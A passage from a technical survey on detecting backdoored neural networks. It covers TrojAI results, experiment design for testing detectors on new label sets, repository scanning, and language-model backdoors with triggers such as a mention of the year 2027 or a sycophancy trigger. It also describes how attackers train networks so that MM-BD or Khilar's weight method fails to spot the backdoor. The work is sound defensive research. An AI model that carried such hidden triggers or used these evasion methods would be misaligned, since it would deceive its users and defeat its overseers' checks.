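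| Networks | Neural Cleanse | MNTD | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 57% | 73% | 87% |
| Patch of random noise | 97% | 83% | 100% |
| Patch of one colour | 77% | 30% | 100% |
| Semi-transparent patch | 33% | 87% | 100% |
| One brightened pixel | 37% | 7% | 100% |
| Faint chessboard over the image | 100% | 60% | 90% |

MNTD did worst on the single-pixel trigger, which is unlike the patches and overlays in Xu and colleagues' method for training shadow models. Neural Cleanse did badly on the semi-transparent patch, probably because its search favours small, opaque triggers.

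MM-BD did less well in other researchers' tests. It scored well below BPROM in Huang and colleagues' comparison. Mirzaei and colleagues found it 79% accurate on single-target attacks but hardly better than guessing on four later TrojAI rounds, where its accuracy was 51% to 56%.

Results for MNTD vary even more. Xu and colleagues reported nearly perfect all-to-all results, but Xiang and colleagues found that MNTD detected none of their 20 all-to-all networks on CIFAR-10. Mirzaei and colleagues report 24% accuracy on a test set that was half clean and half all-to-all. Reversing every verdict would have given 76%, so the low accuracy may reflect a badly placed threshold more than a lack of evidence in the outputs. In all of these comparisons, the researchers' own method did best on average, so a defender should be wary of relying on any single comparison.

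MNTD must check even more networks to make up for its preparation time when the alternative is MM-BD rather than Neural Cleanse. Preparing MNTD for CIFAR-10 took 32 hours, enough time for MM-BD to check about 4,200 networks at 27 seconds each. But MM-BD's search needs the network's gradients, so a defender who can only send queries cannot use it.

An attacker who knows which trace a detector looks for can also train the network to hide it. Wang, Xiang and colleagues did this by reducing the target class's margin and increasing the other classes' margins during training. The backdoor still worked 96% of the time, the network classified 89% of clean images correctly, and MM-BD gave it a p-value of 0.34, far above the detection threshold. The extra training took nearly 11 hours.

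## Testing a detector on label sets it has not seen

Nobody seems to have cleanly tested a learned detector on label sets absent from its training, though such a test would not be hard to set up. The closest large body of evidence comes from TrojAI, the US government programme whose early rounds used traffic-sign networks with different numbers of classes. Other things also changed between rounds, so it is hard to tell how much of a result is due to the label sets.

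### Holding out whole label sets

A sound test changes only the label set. CIFAR-100 suits this because a researcher can train networks on any 10, 20 or 50 of its 100 classes while keeping the image size, architecture and trigger types the same.

New classes and a new number of classes could each cause trouble. To separate them, the researcher can split the 100 classes into halves A and B, train the detector on 10-class and 20-class networks from half A, freeze it, and test it on five groups:

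| Test networks | New classes? | New number of classes? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 classes from A | No | No |
| 10 classes from B | Yes | No |
| 50 classes from A | No | Yes |
| 50 classes from B | Yes | Yes |
| All 100 classes | Half of them | Yes |

If the AUC falls only in the groups with 50 and 100 classes, the number of classes is the problem. Each 10-class or 20-class network should have its own randomly drawn classes, because networks that share the same ten classes test only one label set. Each half contains only one set of 50 classes, so the researcher should repeat the test with several splits.

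A low AUC might also mean that backdoors are harder for any detector to find in the new networks. To check this, the researcher can retrain the detector on networks with the new label set. If the retrained version scores 0.95 and the frozen one 0.70, the detector has failed to transfer, but if both score 0.70, backdoors in the new networks are harder to find.

The amount of poisoning is also hard to keep comparable when the number of classes changes. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. Suppose the researcher adds doctored images equal to 5% of the clean ones, all labelled as the target class. With 10 classes, that is 250 doctored images, or a third of all images labelled as the target. With 100 classes, it is 2,500, or 83%, which could make the backdoor easier to detect. Adding 250 doctored images in both cases keeps that share at a third, but they then equal only 0.5% of the clean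 images in the 100-class case. Since neither choice keeps both proportions constant, it would be best to try both and report the attack success rates.

The researcher should report a separate AUC for each group, along with the false alarms and missed backdoors at a threshold chosen on the training label sets. A shift that moves clean and backdoored networks' scores by the same amount would leave the AUC unchanged but could change the number of these errors.

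### How many networks the test needs

Small tests give imprecise AUCs. A common estimate of the standard error, the Hanley–McNeil formula, uses the AUC, A, and the numbers of backdoored and clean networks, n_b and n_c:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n_b − 1)(Q_1 − A²) + (n_c − 1)(Q_2 − A²)] / (n_b · n_c)

Here Q_1 = A/(2 − A) and Q_2 = 2A²/(1 + A). With 16 networks of each kind and an AUC of 0.85, the numerator is 0.128 + 0.249 + 0.879 = 1.256. Dividing by 256 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.07, so the true AUC could plausibly be between 0.71 and 0.99.

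| Networks of each kind | Standard error at an AUC of 0.85 |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.070 |
| 50 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 0.028 |
| 250 | 0.017 |

Comparing two groups of networks is even less precise. If a detector scores 0.95 on 32 networks with familiar label sets and 0.85 on 32 with new ones, the difference of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.08, so it could easily be due to chance.

Estimating error rates at a fixed threshold requires even more networks. A detector that wrongly flags 17% of clean networks still has a 5% chance of flagging none of 16. A test with no false alarms among 16 clean networks therefore doesn't rule out a false-alarm rate near 17%, which would be far too high for most uses.

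### TrojAI's first four rounds

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI in 2019. NIST supplied labelled training networks for each round, and research teams submitted detectors to a server that ran them on hidden test networks from the same distribution. The first four rounds all used synthetic traffic signs on photographs of roads:

| Round | Classes per network | Main changes | Training networks | Test networks |
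|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | – | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 to 25 | Photo-filter triggers, more architectures, backdoors limited to one or two source classes | 1,104 | 144 |
| 3 | 5 to 25 | Adversarial training | 1,008 | 288 |
| 4 | Probably fewer than 75 | Several triggers at once, triggers with conditions | 1,008 | 288 |

The number of classes was one of three factors that NIST deliberately varied in round 2. Half of the design called for 10 classes and half for 20, give or take five. The round 3 collection, *image-classification-dec2020*, kept this design and added adversarial training, which trains a network partly on images altered to fool it.

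TrojAI's *Round4 Is Now Live* (2020) announced that round 4 had more complicated triggers. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2020) records that the round 4 networks also had adversarial training. The upper limit in the table comes from *AI Model Utilization Measurements For Finding Class Encoding Patterns* (2022), which reused the round 4 software and increased the number of classes to 75 and 95.

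Label sets already differed in meaning in round 1. Every network had five classes, but NIST chose them from a pool of 600 invented signs, so the third output, for example, had no fixed meaning across networks.

### What mixed label sets demanded of detectors

Universal Litmus Patterns did badly even when every network had the same number of classes. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, trained this detector on 500 round 1 networks and got an AUC of 0.59 on the test networks. They suspected that it failed because the classes differed between networks and because it overfitted to triggers that had little in common.

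Sikka and colleagues got a similar AUC of 0.55 on round 1 and only 0.54 on a collection of handwritten-digit networks. Those networks all had the same ten classes, so changing classes cannot fully explain the low AUCs. Neither group reports a result for litmus patterns on the rounds with mixed class counts.

From round 2 onwards, a backdoor might work on only one source class, so a thorough trigger search had to try every target class alone and every pair of source and target classes. For K classes, that makes K + K(K − 1) = K² searches, or 25 for 5 classes and 625 for 25 classes. Shen and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse took about 10 minutes per network on round 1 and more than 8 hours on the later rounds, while the round 2 server allowed an average of 10 minutes.

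Their own detector, K-Arm, runs every search briefly and then concentrates on those whose triggers are small or shrinking quickly. It picks a search at random 30% of the time, in case the search that would find the backdoor starts slowly. A preliminary check also rules out target classes that rarely have a high logit on clean images.

To avoid false alarms from pairs of similar signs, K-Arm searches in both directions, because a natural resemblance usually works both ways and a backdoor usually doesn't. On networks with polygon triggers from rounds 2 to 4, this raised the AUC from 0.76–0.80 to 0.89–0.91.

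K-Arm scored 0.90 or 0.91 on the hidden test networks in all four rounds, and Shen and colleagues used the same trigger-size threshold for all TrojAI networks. K-Arm is not a learned detector, but its results suggest that some evidence of a backdoor stays on a similar scale when the number of classes changes.

Learned detectors had to turn networks of different sizes into comparable inputs. Sikka and colleagues did this by pooling one accuracy curve per class. Another solution was to use a measurement that gives the same number of values for any network.

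### Training on 5 classes and testing on up to 25

*TOP* (2021) describes a detector of this kind. A small change that fools a network on one image is more likely to fool it on other images if the network is backdoored than if it is clean. The defender measures this effect for changes of many strengths, and a logistic regression combines the measurements into a probability that the network is backdoored.

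TOP's designers trained the detector on each of the first three rounds and tested each version on all three:

| Trained on | AUC on round 1 | AUC on round 2 | AUC on round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Round 2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Round 3 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The rows are most likely the training rounds. Otherwise, a detector trained on round 1 would have done much better on round 2 than one trained on round 2 itself.

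On that reading, a detector trained only on 5-class networks did almost as well on networks with 5 to 25 classes as one trained on the mixture. It also worked on new architectures and photo-filter triggers. This is the closest result to a successful test on unseen label sets, but the AUC of 0.77 is modest. In another experiment, TOP reached 0.85 on round 2 after training on a quarter of that round's training networks, so not retraining may lower the AUC by more than 0.01.

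Round 2 includes some 5-class networks, but the designers don't report the AUC by number of classes or the errors at a threshold carried over from round 1, both of which a defender would need to know. For CIFAR-10, they kept the same measurements but retrained the logistic regression on eight CIFAR-10 networks, so their AUC of 0.84 there is not evidence of transfer.

The detector trained on round 3 did much worse on round 1 (0.68) than the one trained on round 2 (0.88). Rounds 2 and 3 have the same range of class counts, so the number of classes can't explain the difference. The cause is probably adversarial training, which makes a network harder to fool with small changes. TOP measures those changes, so a detector trained only on adversarially trained networks may misclassify ordinary ones.

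### Running detectors on other rounds

Reese and colleagues describe a larger experiment, in which TrojAI's evaluators ran the detectors submitted to rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the networks from all three rounds. Many detectors did poorly even on their own round. The table summarises the results for the more successful teams:

| Team | Submitted to | Round 2 networks | Round 3 networks | Round 4 networks |
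|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Round 2 | Good | Weak | Poor |
| SRI | Round 2 | Good | Weak | Weak |
| ARM-UCSD | Round 3 | Poor | Good | Poor |
| SRI | Round 3 | Weak | Fairly good | Weak |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Round 3 | Good for several entries | Good | Poor |
| SRI | Round 4 | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Round 4 | Good for some entries | Fair for some entries | Good |

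With each round, some teams' entries got better at transferring to other rounds, and Reese and colleagues name Perspecta-PurdueRutgers as an example. K-Arm's designers worked at Purdue and Rutgers, so some of that team's entries were probably versions of K-Arm. If so, the team's transfer between rounds came at least partly from searching for triggers, not from learning a rule from example networks.

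The improvement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because by round 4 the teams had worked with labelled networks from rounds 2 and 3 and could have used them to design or tune their detectors. Running the round 2 entries on round 4 networks is a fairer test of transfer, since those networks did not exist when the teams built the detectors, and none of the entries did well on it.

The evaluators measured cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes. Giving every network a probability of 0.5 results in a loss of 0.69, and a team passed a round if its loss was below about 0.35. A detector can have a poor loss even if it ranks the networks perfectly. For example, if it gives every clean network a probability of 0.80 and every backdoored one 0.95, its AUC is 1.0 but its average loss is 0.83, which is worse than guessing. Some of the failures may therefore be due to poor calibration,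 which a defender could correct with a few labelled networks from the new round.

Class counts are only one possible cause of the failures. ARM-UCSD's round 3 detectors did poorly on round 2, although both rounds have between 5 and 25 classes. The main intended difference between those rounds was adversarial training. NIST used two methods and three strengths of alteration, and applied the training to either 10% or 30% of the batches. Round 4 changed the triggers as well as the number of classes. The evaluators left out round 1, the only one of the four rounds in which all networks had the same number of classes.

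They also looked for overfitting within round 4. Three early entries from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers did very well on the training networks but poorly on two sets of hidden networks. The team's next entry did worse on the training networks but well enough on the hidden ones to pass the round. A detector can evidently memorise its training networks and then do poorly on new ones from the same distribution. A test on new label sets should therefore include new networks with familiar label sets for comparison.

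### Whether the number of classes affects accuracy

TrojAI's evaluators also studied which properties of a network cause detectors to make mistakes. They selected detectors that had done well in a round and trained a decision tree for each one, to predict the detector's behaviour from properties such as the number of classes, the trigger and the training settings. They used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that contributed to it, to estimate how much each property mattered.

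In round 4, the number of classes shifted detection accuracy by an average of 5.4 percentage points. That figure includes networks with 75 and 95 classes, which the evaluators treated as outliers. With those networks excluded, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's detectors seemed to have more trouble with networks that had few classes, and SRI's with networks that had many. The evaluators concluded that the effect depended more on the teams' methods than on the networks.

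The outliers appear to be the 108 networks from *AI Model Utilization Measurements For Finding Class Encoding Patterns*, and they come close to a controlled test. The researchers trained three architectures with no trigger, a polygon trigger or a photo-filter trigger, which gives 18 clean and 36 backdoored networks for each class count. They used only two training datasets per class count, so the networks represent few independent label sets. The sensitivity study does not report separate AUCs for the 75-class and 95-class networks, which would still show how detectors built for round 4 handled class counts outside that round's normal range.

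Later rounds gave a more consistent picture. The figures below are the average accuracy of the selected detectors:

| Round | Task | Shorter label sets | Longer label sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Image classification | 76% (fewer than 15 classes) | 87% (more than 15) |
| 13 | Object detection | 73% (fewer than 6 classes) | 83% (6 or more) |

Networks with few classes were harder in both rounds, perhaps partly because a method that looks for an unusual class has fewer classes to compare. Sikka and colleagues gave this explanation for their Neural Cleanse scores, which were 0.50 on round 1 but 0.63 and 0.61 on rounds 2 and 3. However, Shen and colleagues got 0.73 with Neural Cleanse on round 1, so the comparison is unreliable.

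The published margins also understate the uncertainty in the table's differences. For round 11's shorter label sets, Reese and colleagues give a margin of 1.6 points, which would be right for about 2,800 independent verdicts. But those verdicts came from 96 detectors and cover only about 29 networks. If all the detectors made the same mistakes, the margin would be about 15 points. The real margin is probably between the two, since the detectors came from six teams with different methods.

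These results concern detectors built for rounds with mixed class counts, so they don't measure transfer, but they show why a transfer test needs a retrained detector for comparison. If a detector trained on networks with many classes did badly on 5-class networks, the reason could be that the label sets are new or that backdoors are harder to detect in networks with few classes.

### What each detector's tests support

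The table sorts learned detectors by the kind of generalisation their published tests support. Linear weight classification appears under two kinds because Huster and colleagues retrained it for every round, but round 11 mixed networks with different numbers of classes. The table leaves out K-Arm and the other class-scoring methods because they don't learn from networks with particular label sets.

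| Detector | Label sets in training and testing | Generalisation supported |
|---|---|---|
| MNTD | The same task each time | Retrained per task |
| Universal Litmus Patterns | The same image collection each time | Retrained per task |
| BPROM | The same label set each time, with 10 to 1,000 classes | Retrained per task |
| PEFTGuard | The same text dataset each time | Retrained per task |
| Linear weight classification | The same TrojAI round each time, with mixed class counts in round 11 | Retrained per task, and joint training across class counts |
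| TABDet | The same three language tasks | Joint training |
| Z-PEFT | The same four kinds of text dataset | Joint training |
| Accuracy curves (Sikka and colleagues) | The same mixture of 5 to 25 classes | Joint training |
| SRI's confusion tables | Mixed class counts in object detection | Joint training |
| *TOP* | 5 classes in training, 5 to 25 in testing | Unseen label sets in part, with other changes at the same time |

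## Vetting a mixed collection of models in practice

A model repository or large buyer may receive classifiers with dozens of different label sets. No learned detector has passed a clean test on label sets absent from its training, so running one detector on the whole collection would be risky. A safer plan is to group similar models, choose a detector for each group, and search for triggers only in the models the detectors flag.

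### Grouping the models

For each model, the defender should record the task, the architecture, the classes and their order, and the model it was fine-tuned from, if any. Models with the same task, classes and architecture form a group. If two models have the same classes in different orders, the defender can rearrange the outputs by class name and put both in one group.

A backdoor can survive retraining, as Gu and colleagues showed with Swedish traffic signs. If a group's starting network had a backdoor, every model in the group may have inherited it, and none will stand out from the others. The defender should therefore inspect the starting network too.

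### Choosing a detector for each group

The choice of detector depends most on whether the defender has access to the weights. A defender who can only send queries cannot use MM-BD, Neural Cleanse or any other detector that reads weights. Clean data is the next most important factor, because a defender without labelled examples of the classes cannot train shadow models. A defender with neither weights nor data can use almost no detectors, and may have to require access to the weights as a condition of purchase.

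Whether retraining is worthwhile then depends on the number of models. Suppose a buyer has 700 photograph classifiers like the CIFAR-10 networks in earlier tests. If the buyer has the weights, MM-BD would finish long before MNTD was ready. If the buyer can only query the models, MNTD's 32 hours of preparation would average under 3 minutes per model. MNTD would also send only 7,000 queries, whereas BPROM could need 70 million if tuning the border for each model took 100,000.

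With seven models instead of 700, MNTD's preparation time would average more than 4 hours per model. BPROM, which needs only 20 shadow models, would then be the better choice.

The number of classes matters most when it is very small, because methods that look for an unusual class cannot work with two classes and are unreliable with three. The table gives a reasonable first check for each kind of group:

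| Group | First check |
|---|---|
| Many models, queries only, clean data | MNTD, retrained for the label set |
| Few models, queries only, clean data | BPROM or DeBackdoor |
| Many models fine-tuned from one network, weights and clean data | Linear weight classifier, trained on about 50 example networks |
| Few models, weights, ten or more classes | MM-BD |
| Few models, two or three classes, clean data | DeBackdoor, which judges each class separately |
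| Tasks that a jointly trained detector has already covered | That detector, such as TABDet for sentiment networks |

These choices also depend on the attack. MM-BD compares classes with one another, for example, so it can miss an all-to-all backdoor.

Models that fail the first check go on to a slower trigger search. Experience in the TrojAI programme supports this order. Reese and colleagues describe weight analysis as fast and best suited to smaller models with reference networks available. They call trigger search arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew, but it takes much more computation.

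Trigger search also produces evidence that the defender can check. If the search finds a small sticker, the defender can paste it onto new photographs and measure how often it changes the label. A working sticker doesn't prove that anybody planted a backdoor. Reese and colleagues found that networks can develop similar weaknesses, which they call natural trojans, by learning shortcuts from ordinary data, such as always associating cows with grass. A buyer may want to reject such a network anyway, since an attacker could exploit the weakness.

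### Why each group needs its own threshold

A detector can rank the models in every group perfectly and still fail when one threshold covers them all. Lelle's adapters, whose scores shift with their rank, are an example. The table gives the score ranges, multiplied by 100,000:

| Adapter rank | Clean | Backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 |
| 16 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 |
| 32 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 |

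Within each rank, the detector scores every backdoored adapter above every clean one, but it also scores all the clean adapters of rank 32 above all the backdoored ones of rank 16. If each rank had equal numbers of clean and backdoored adapters, the AUC for the whole collection would be only 0.67. A new label set can shift a detector's scores in the same way.

Dividing each score by the midpoint of the clean range for its rank removes most of the shift. The clean adapters then score at most 1.024, and the backdoored ones at least 1.023. A single threshold of 1.024 would produce no false alarms and miss very few backdoors. To make this correction, the defender needs some clean models from each group but no backdoored ones.

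The number of clean models limits how low a false-alarm rate the defender can set. Suppose the defender scores n clean models from a group and uses the highest score as the threshold. If a new clean model comes from the same distribution, each of the n + 1 models is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is

1 / (n + 1)

A 5% false-alarm rate therefore requires 19 clean models per group, and a 1% rate requires 99. Lelle had only three or four clean adapters at each rank, which would give an expected false-alarm rate of 20% to 25% on new adapters.

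A defender without known clean models can compare the suspect models with each other, for example by running trigger search on the highest-scoring 5% of each group. This works for large groups in which backdoors are rare. It fails if one supplier planted backdoors in most of a group, and it doesn't suit small groups, since 5% of ten models is less than one model.

Some scores need less correction than others. Lelle also built a detector that puts a fixed set of phrases in front of prompts and measures how often each phrase changes the verdict from "attack" to "harmless". These rates range from 0 to 1 for any model. Thresholds set on a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model also worked on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model and a small Llama model, but the weight-based score needed recalibrating.

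The phrases still have to resemble the trigger. On the first model, the AUC dropped from 1.00 to about 0.92 when they didn't. All the adapters had the same two labels, so these results don't show that the thresholds would work for a longer label set.

### Ten backdoors among 10,000 models

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose a repository has 10,000 models, of which 10 have backdoors, and a detector finds 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. The detector catches 9 of the 10 backdoored models and flags about 500 of the 9,990 clean ones.

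If π is the share of models with backdoors, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged models that really have backdoors is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here, the share of flagged models that are actually backdoored is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.04995), or 1.8%. Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase that share only to 2.0%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would leave about 50 false alarms and increase the share to 15%. For a large collection, the false-alarm rate deserves more attention than the AUC, because a detector can have a high AUC and still have too high a false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold.

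Small tests cannot establish such low false-alarm rates. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated each of their detectors on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then found no false alarms among 50 new clean adapters. That result doesn't rule out a rate near 5.8%, or about 580 false alarms per 10,000 clean adapters.

A second check reduces the first check's false alarms to a manageable number. If trigger search also finds 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, both checks will flag about 8 backdoored models and 25 clean ones, few enough to examine by hand.

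Suppose each search takes 3.1 hours, as Neural Cleanse did with 200 classes. Searching the 509 flagged models would take 66 days on one GPU, compared with three and a half years for the whole collection. Neural Cleanse would be a poor choice for these searches because it raises many false alarms on large label sets.

The mistakes may not be independent, though. Two very similar classes can make a clean network look suspicious to both detectors, so it helps if the second check relies on different evidence. Two checks in a row also miss more backdoors than one does, about two of the ten in this example.

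### What repositories scan for

Public repositories mainly scan for malicious code. A model file, particularly one in Python's pickle format, can contain a program that runs when somebody loads the file. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company's model-sharing site scans every file for malware each time a user uploads a change. It also checks for pickle code and leaked passwords or keys, and uses scanners from two security firms, Protect AI and JFrog. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that JFrog's tool analyses any code it finds in a model file, because such code is not always malicious.

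These scanners work at a large scale. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 the firm had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. If a backdoor detector with a 5% false-alarm rate checked one clean model in each repository, it would wrongly flag about 70,000 models.

Code scanners can also be very accurate. The security firm Trail of Bits reports in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that its tool caught all the malicious files in a test and cleared 99% of the safe ones. The firm had made the malicious files by inserting harmful code into ordinary ones. The scanner keeps a list of code that model files may safely import and treats everything else as suspect, but nobody has a comparable list of safe weights.

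Protect AI's scanner looks for one kind of backdoor, which an attacker builds into a network's structure rather than its learned weights. But the stop-sign network from *BadNets* has an ordinary structure and needs no malicious code, so it could pass all these scans.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) makes the same distinction between tampering with code and tampering with weights. Microsoft offers malware scanning for prominent models in Foundry, its model platform, and presents a separate research scanner for backdoors in weights. In November 2026, the security firm CrowdStrike also announced a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment, in *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*. There seems to be no public record of a large repository routinely running a learned backdoor detector on the classifiers it hosts.

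Reese and colleagues advise organisations to combine several safeguards. They recommend having a dedicated team or certification body test models before critical use, checking where data and models came from, filtering inputs, and monitoring models after deployment. They also found that methods rarely transfer easily between domains, which is another reason to test a detector on each group of models before trusting it. According to them, nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that the network is clean. A buyer who confirms a backdoor should therefore replace the model if possible.

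### Language models have no short class list

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its label set is in effect its whole vocabulary. The models in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) have vocabularies of about 49,000 to 152,000 tokens. Models fine-tuned from the same base normally keep the same vocabulary whether they translate, summarise or write code, so a new task does not change the size or order of the outputs.

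But the behaviour an attacker wants may not correspond to any one token in the vocabulary. Khilar's backdoored models agree with whatever answer the user suggests. If the user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the model says Quito, and on another question it repeats a different wrong answer, so no single token is the target class.

Scoring every token would also take too long. Neural Cleanse needed 14.6 seconds per class for face recognition. At that rate, 49,152 tokens would take more than eight days, and the search would still cover only backdoors that produce one particular token.

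A language model used as a classifier again has a short label set. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) includes models instructed to label messages "safe" or "unsafe". A defender could compare only the probabilities of those two words, but that would make the model a two-class network, in which neither class can stand out.

### One detector for several backdoors

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a detector trained on one backdoor works on others. It uses sparse autoencoders, separate networks that convert a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

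They first gave a clean model and a backdoored one the same triggered prompts and measured how much each feature i changed:

Δ_i = average of (z_i in the backdoored model − z_i in the clean model)

Here z_i is the feature's activity. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. Mahmoud and colleagues kept the ten features that changed most and trained a classifier on them to tell triggered prompts from clean ones. They applied the classifier, without retraining, to models with other backdoors. Those backdoors made the models refuse harmless requests, mislabel sentiment, give a fixed hostile reply, withhold help unless the user gave a password, or give unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country.

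The average AUC across six base models ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 with the backdoor used for training included, and from 0.56 to 0.79 without it. Mahmoud and colleagues seem to have used whichever of two classifier types did better on each base model. Results varied widely between backdoors. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.98 for the password backdoor but 0.29 for refusals, where triggered prompts tended to score below clean ones.

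This does test transfer to new behaviours, and the detector partly succeeded. However, it flags inputs, not models. Half of the test prompts contained the real trigger, which somebody vetting an unfamiliar model doesn't have, so the method is better suited to monitoring a model in use.

It also depends on the base model. Each base model has its own autoencoder, with about 16,000 to 131,000 features, so feature 3,459 in one has no fixed counterpart in another. This resembles the problem of class order in image networks.

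The features did not help with every attack. They barely responded to a backdoor that made a model favour answers related to Israel when the prompt mentioned the year 2027. The AUC was 0.52 on a sentiment backdoor that the attacker inserted by editing the weights directly.

*LoRAScan* (2026) also describes a detector for prompts. Across several attacks on adapters, the detector rejected 98.5% of backdoor prompts and accepted 96.6% of clean ones. At that rate, a service that receives a million clean prompts a day would reject about 34,000 of them.

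### Scanning a whole language model

Microsoft's scanner inspects a model before use and doesn't need to know the trigger. It feeds the model the special tokens that normally mark the parts of a conversation, which can make the model repeat fragments of its training data, including poisoned examples. The scanner then searches these fragments for phrases that cause unusual attention patterns in the model or make its output unusually predictable, and returns a ranked list of possible triggers.

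Khilar reports that this method found 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. Microsoft tested models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner needs access to the weights. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, so a backdoor that produces varied insecure code would be harder to find.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 free generations from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, and only one had anything to do with the backdoor. This is a reason for caution, but the experiment tested a single backdoor and used a simpler sampling method than Microsoft's, which tries 510 ways of generating text.

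Hughes and colleagues tested trigger recovery on a larger benchmark of about 800 backdoored models, each with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They gave the defender the weights and the kind of bad behaviour to look for. Gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger, and usually found text instead that makes a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

Simply trying tokens worked better. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they caused the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. However, they had put the trigger on the list themselves, so the result shows that the ranking can identify a trigger that is already on the list, but not that a defender would think to include it. The test also requires about 3.6 million responses per model.

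Thresholds are a problem here too. On one Qwen model trained to label messages, 97% of the random tokens changed "unsafe" to "safe", so a high score did little to distinguish any particular token. A defender should compare each token's score with those of the other tokens tried on the same model, and ideally with its score on a clean version of that model.

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, have been studied less. *EntropyScan* (2026) describes what its authors believe is the first detector that classifies such a model as a whole. The detector uses how the model's attention spreads over an image.

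Khilar's method identifies the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. It needs the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. For every token in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to that token, then compares this change with those in the clean versions. Without that comparison, the method mostly detects changes common to all fine-tuning. The token rankings of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

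With the comparison, the top-ranked token belonged to the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. But Khilar tested no model with more than 500 million weights, and found that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it by adding the detector's score to the training objective as a penalty. This stopped the method from identifying the trigger, while the backdoor still worked every time. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examines, so a defender could check the top token from each place, but Khilar has not measured how many false alarms that would cause on clean models.
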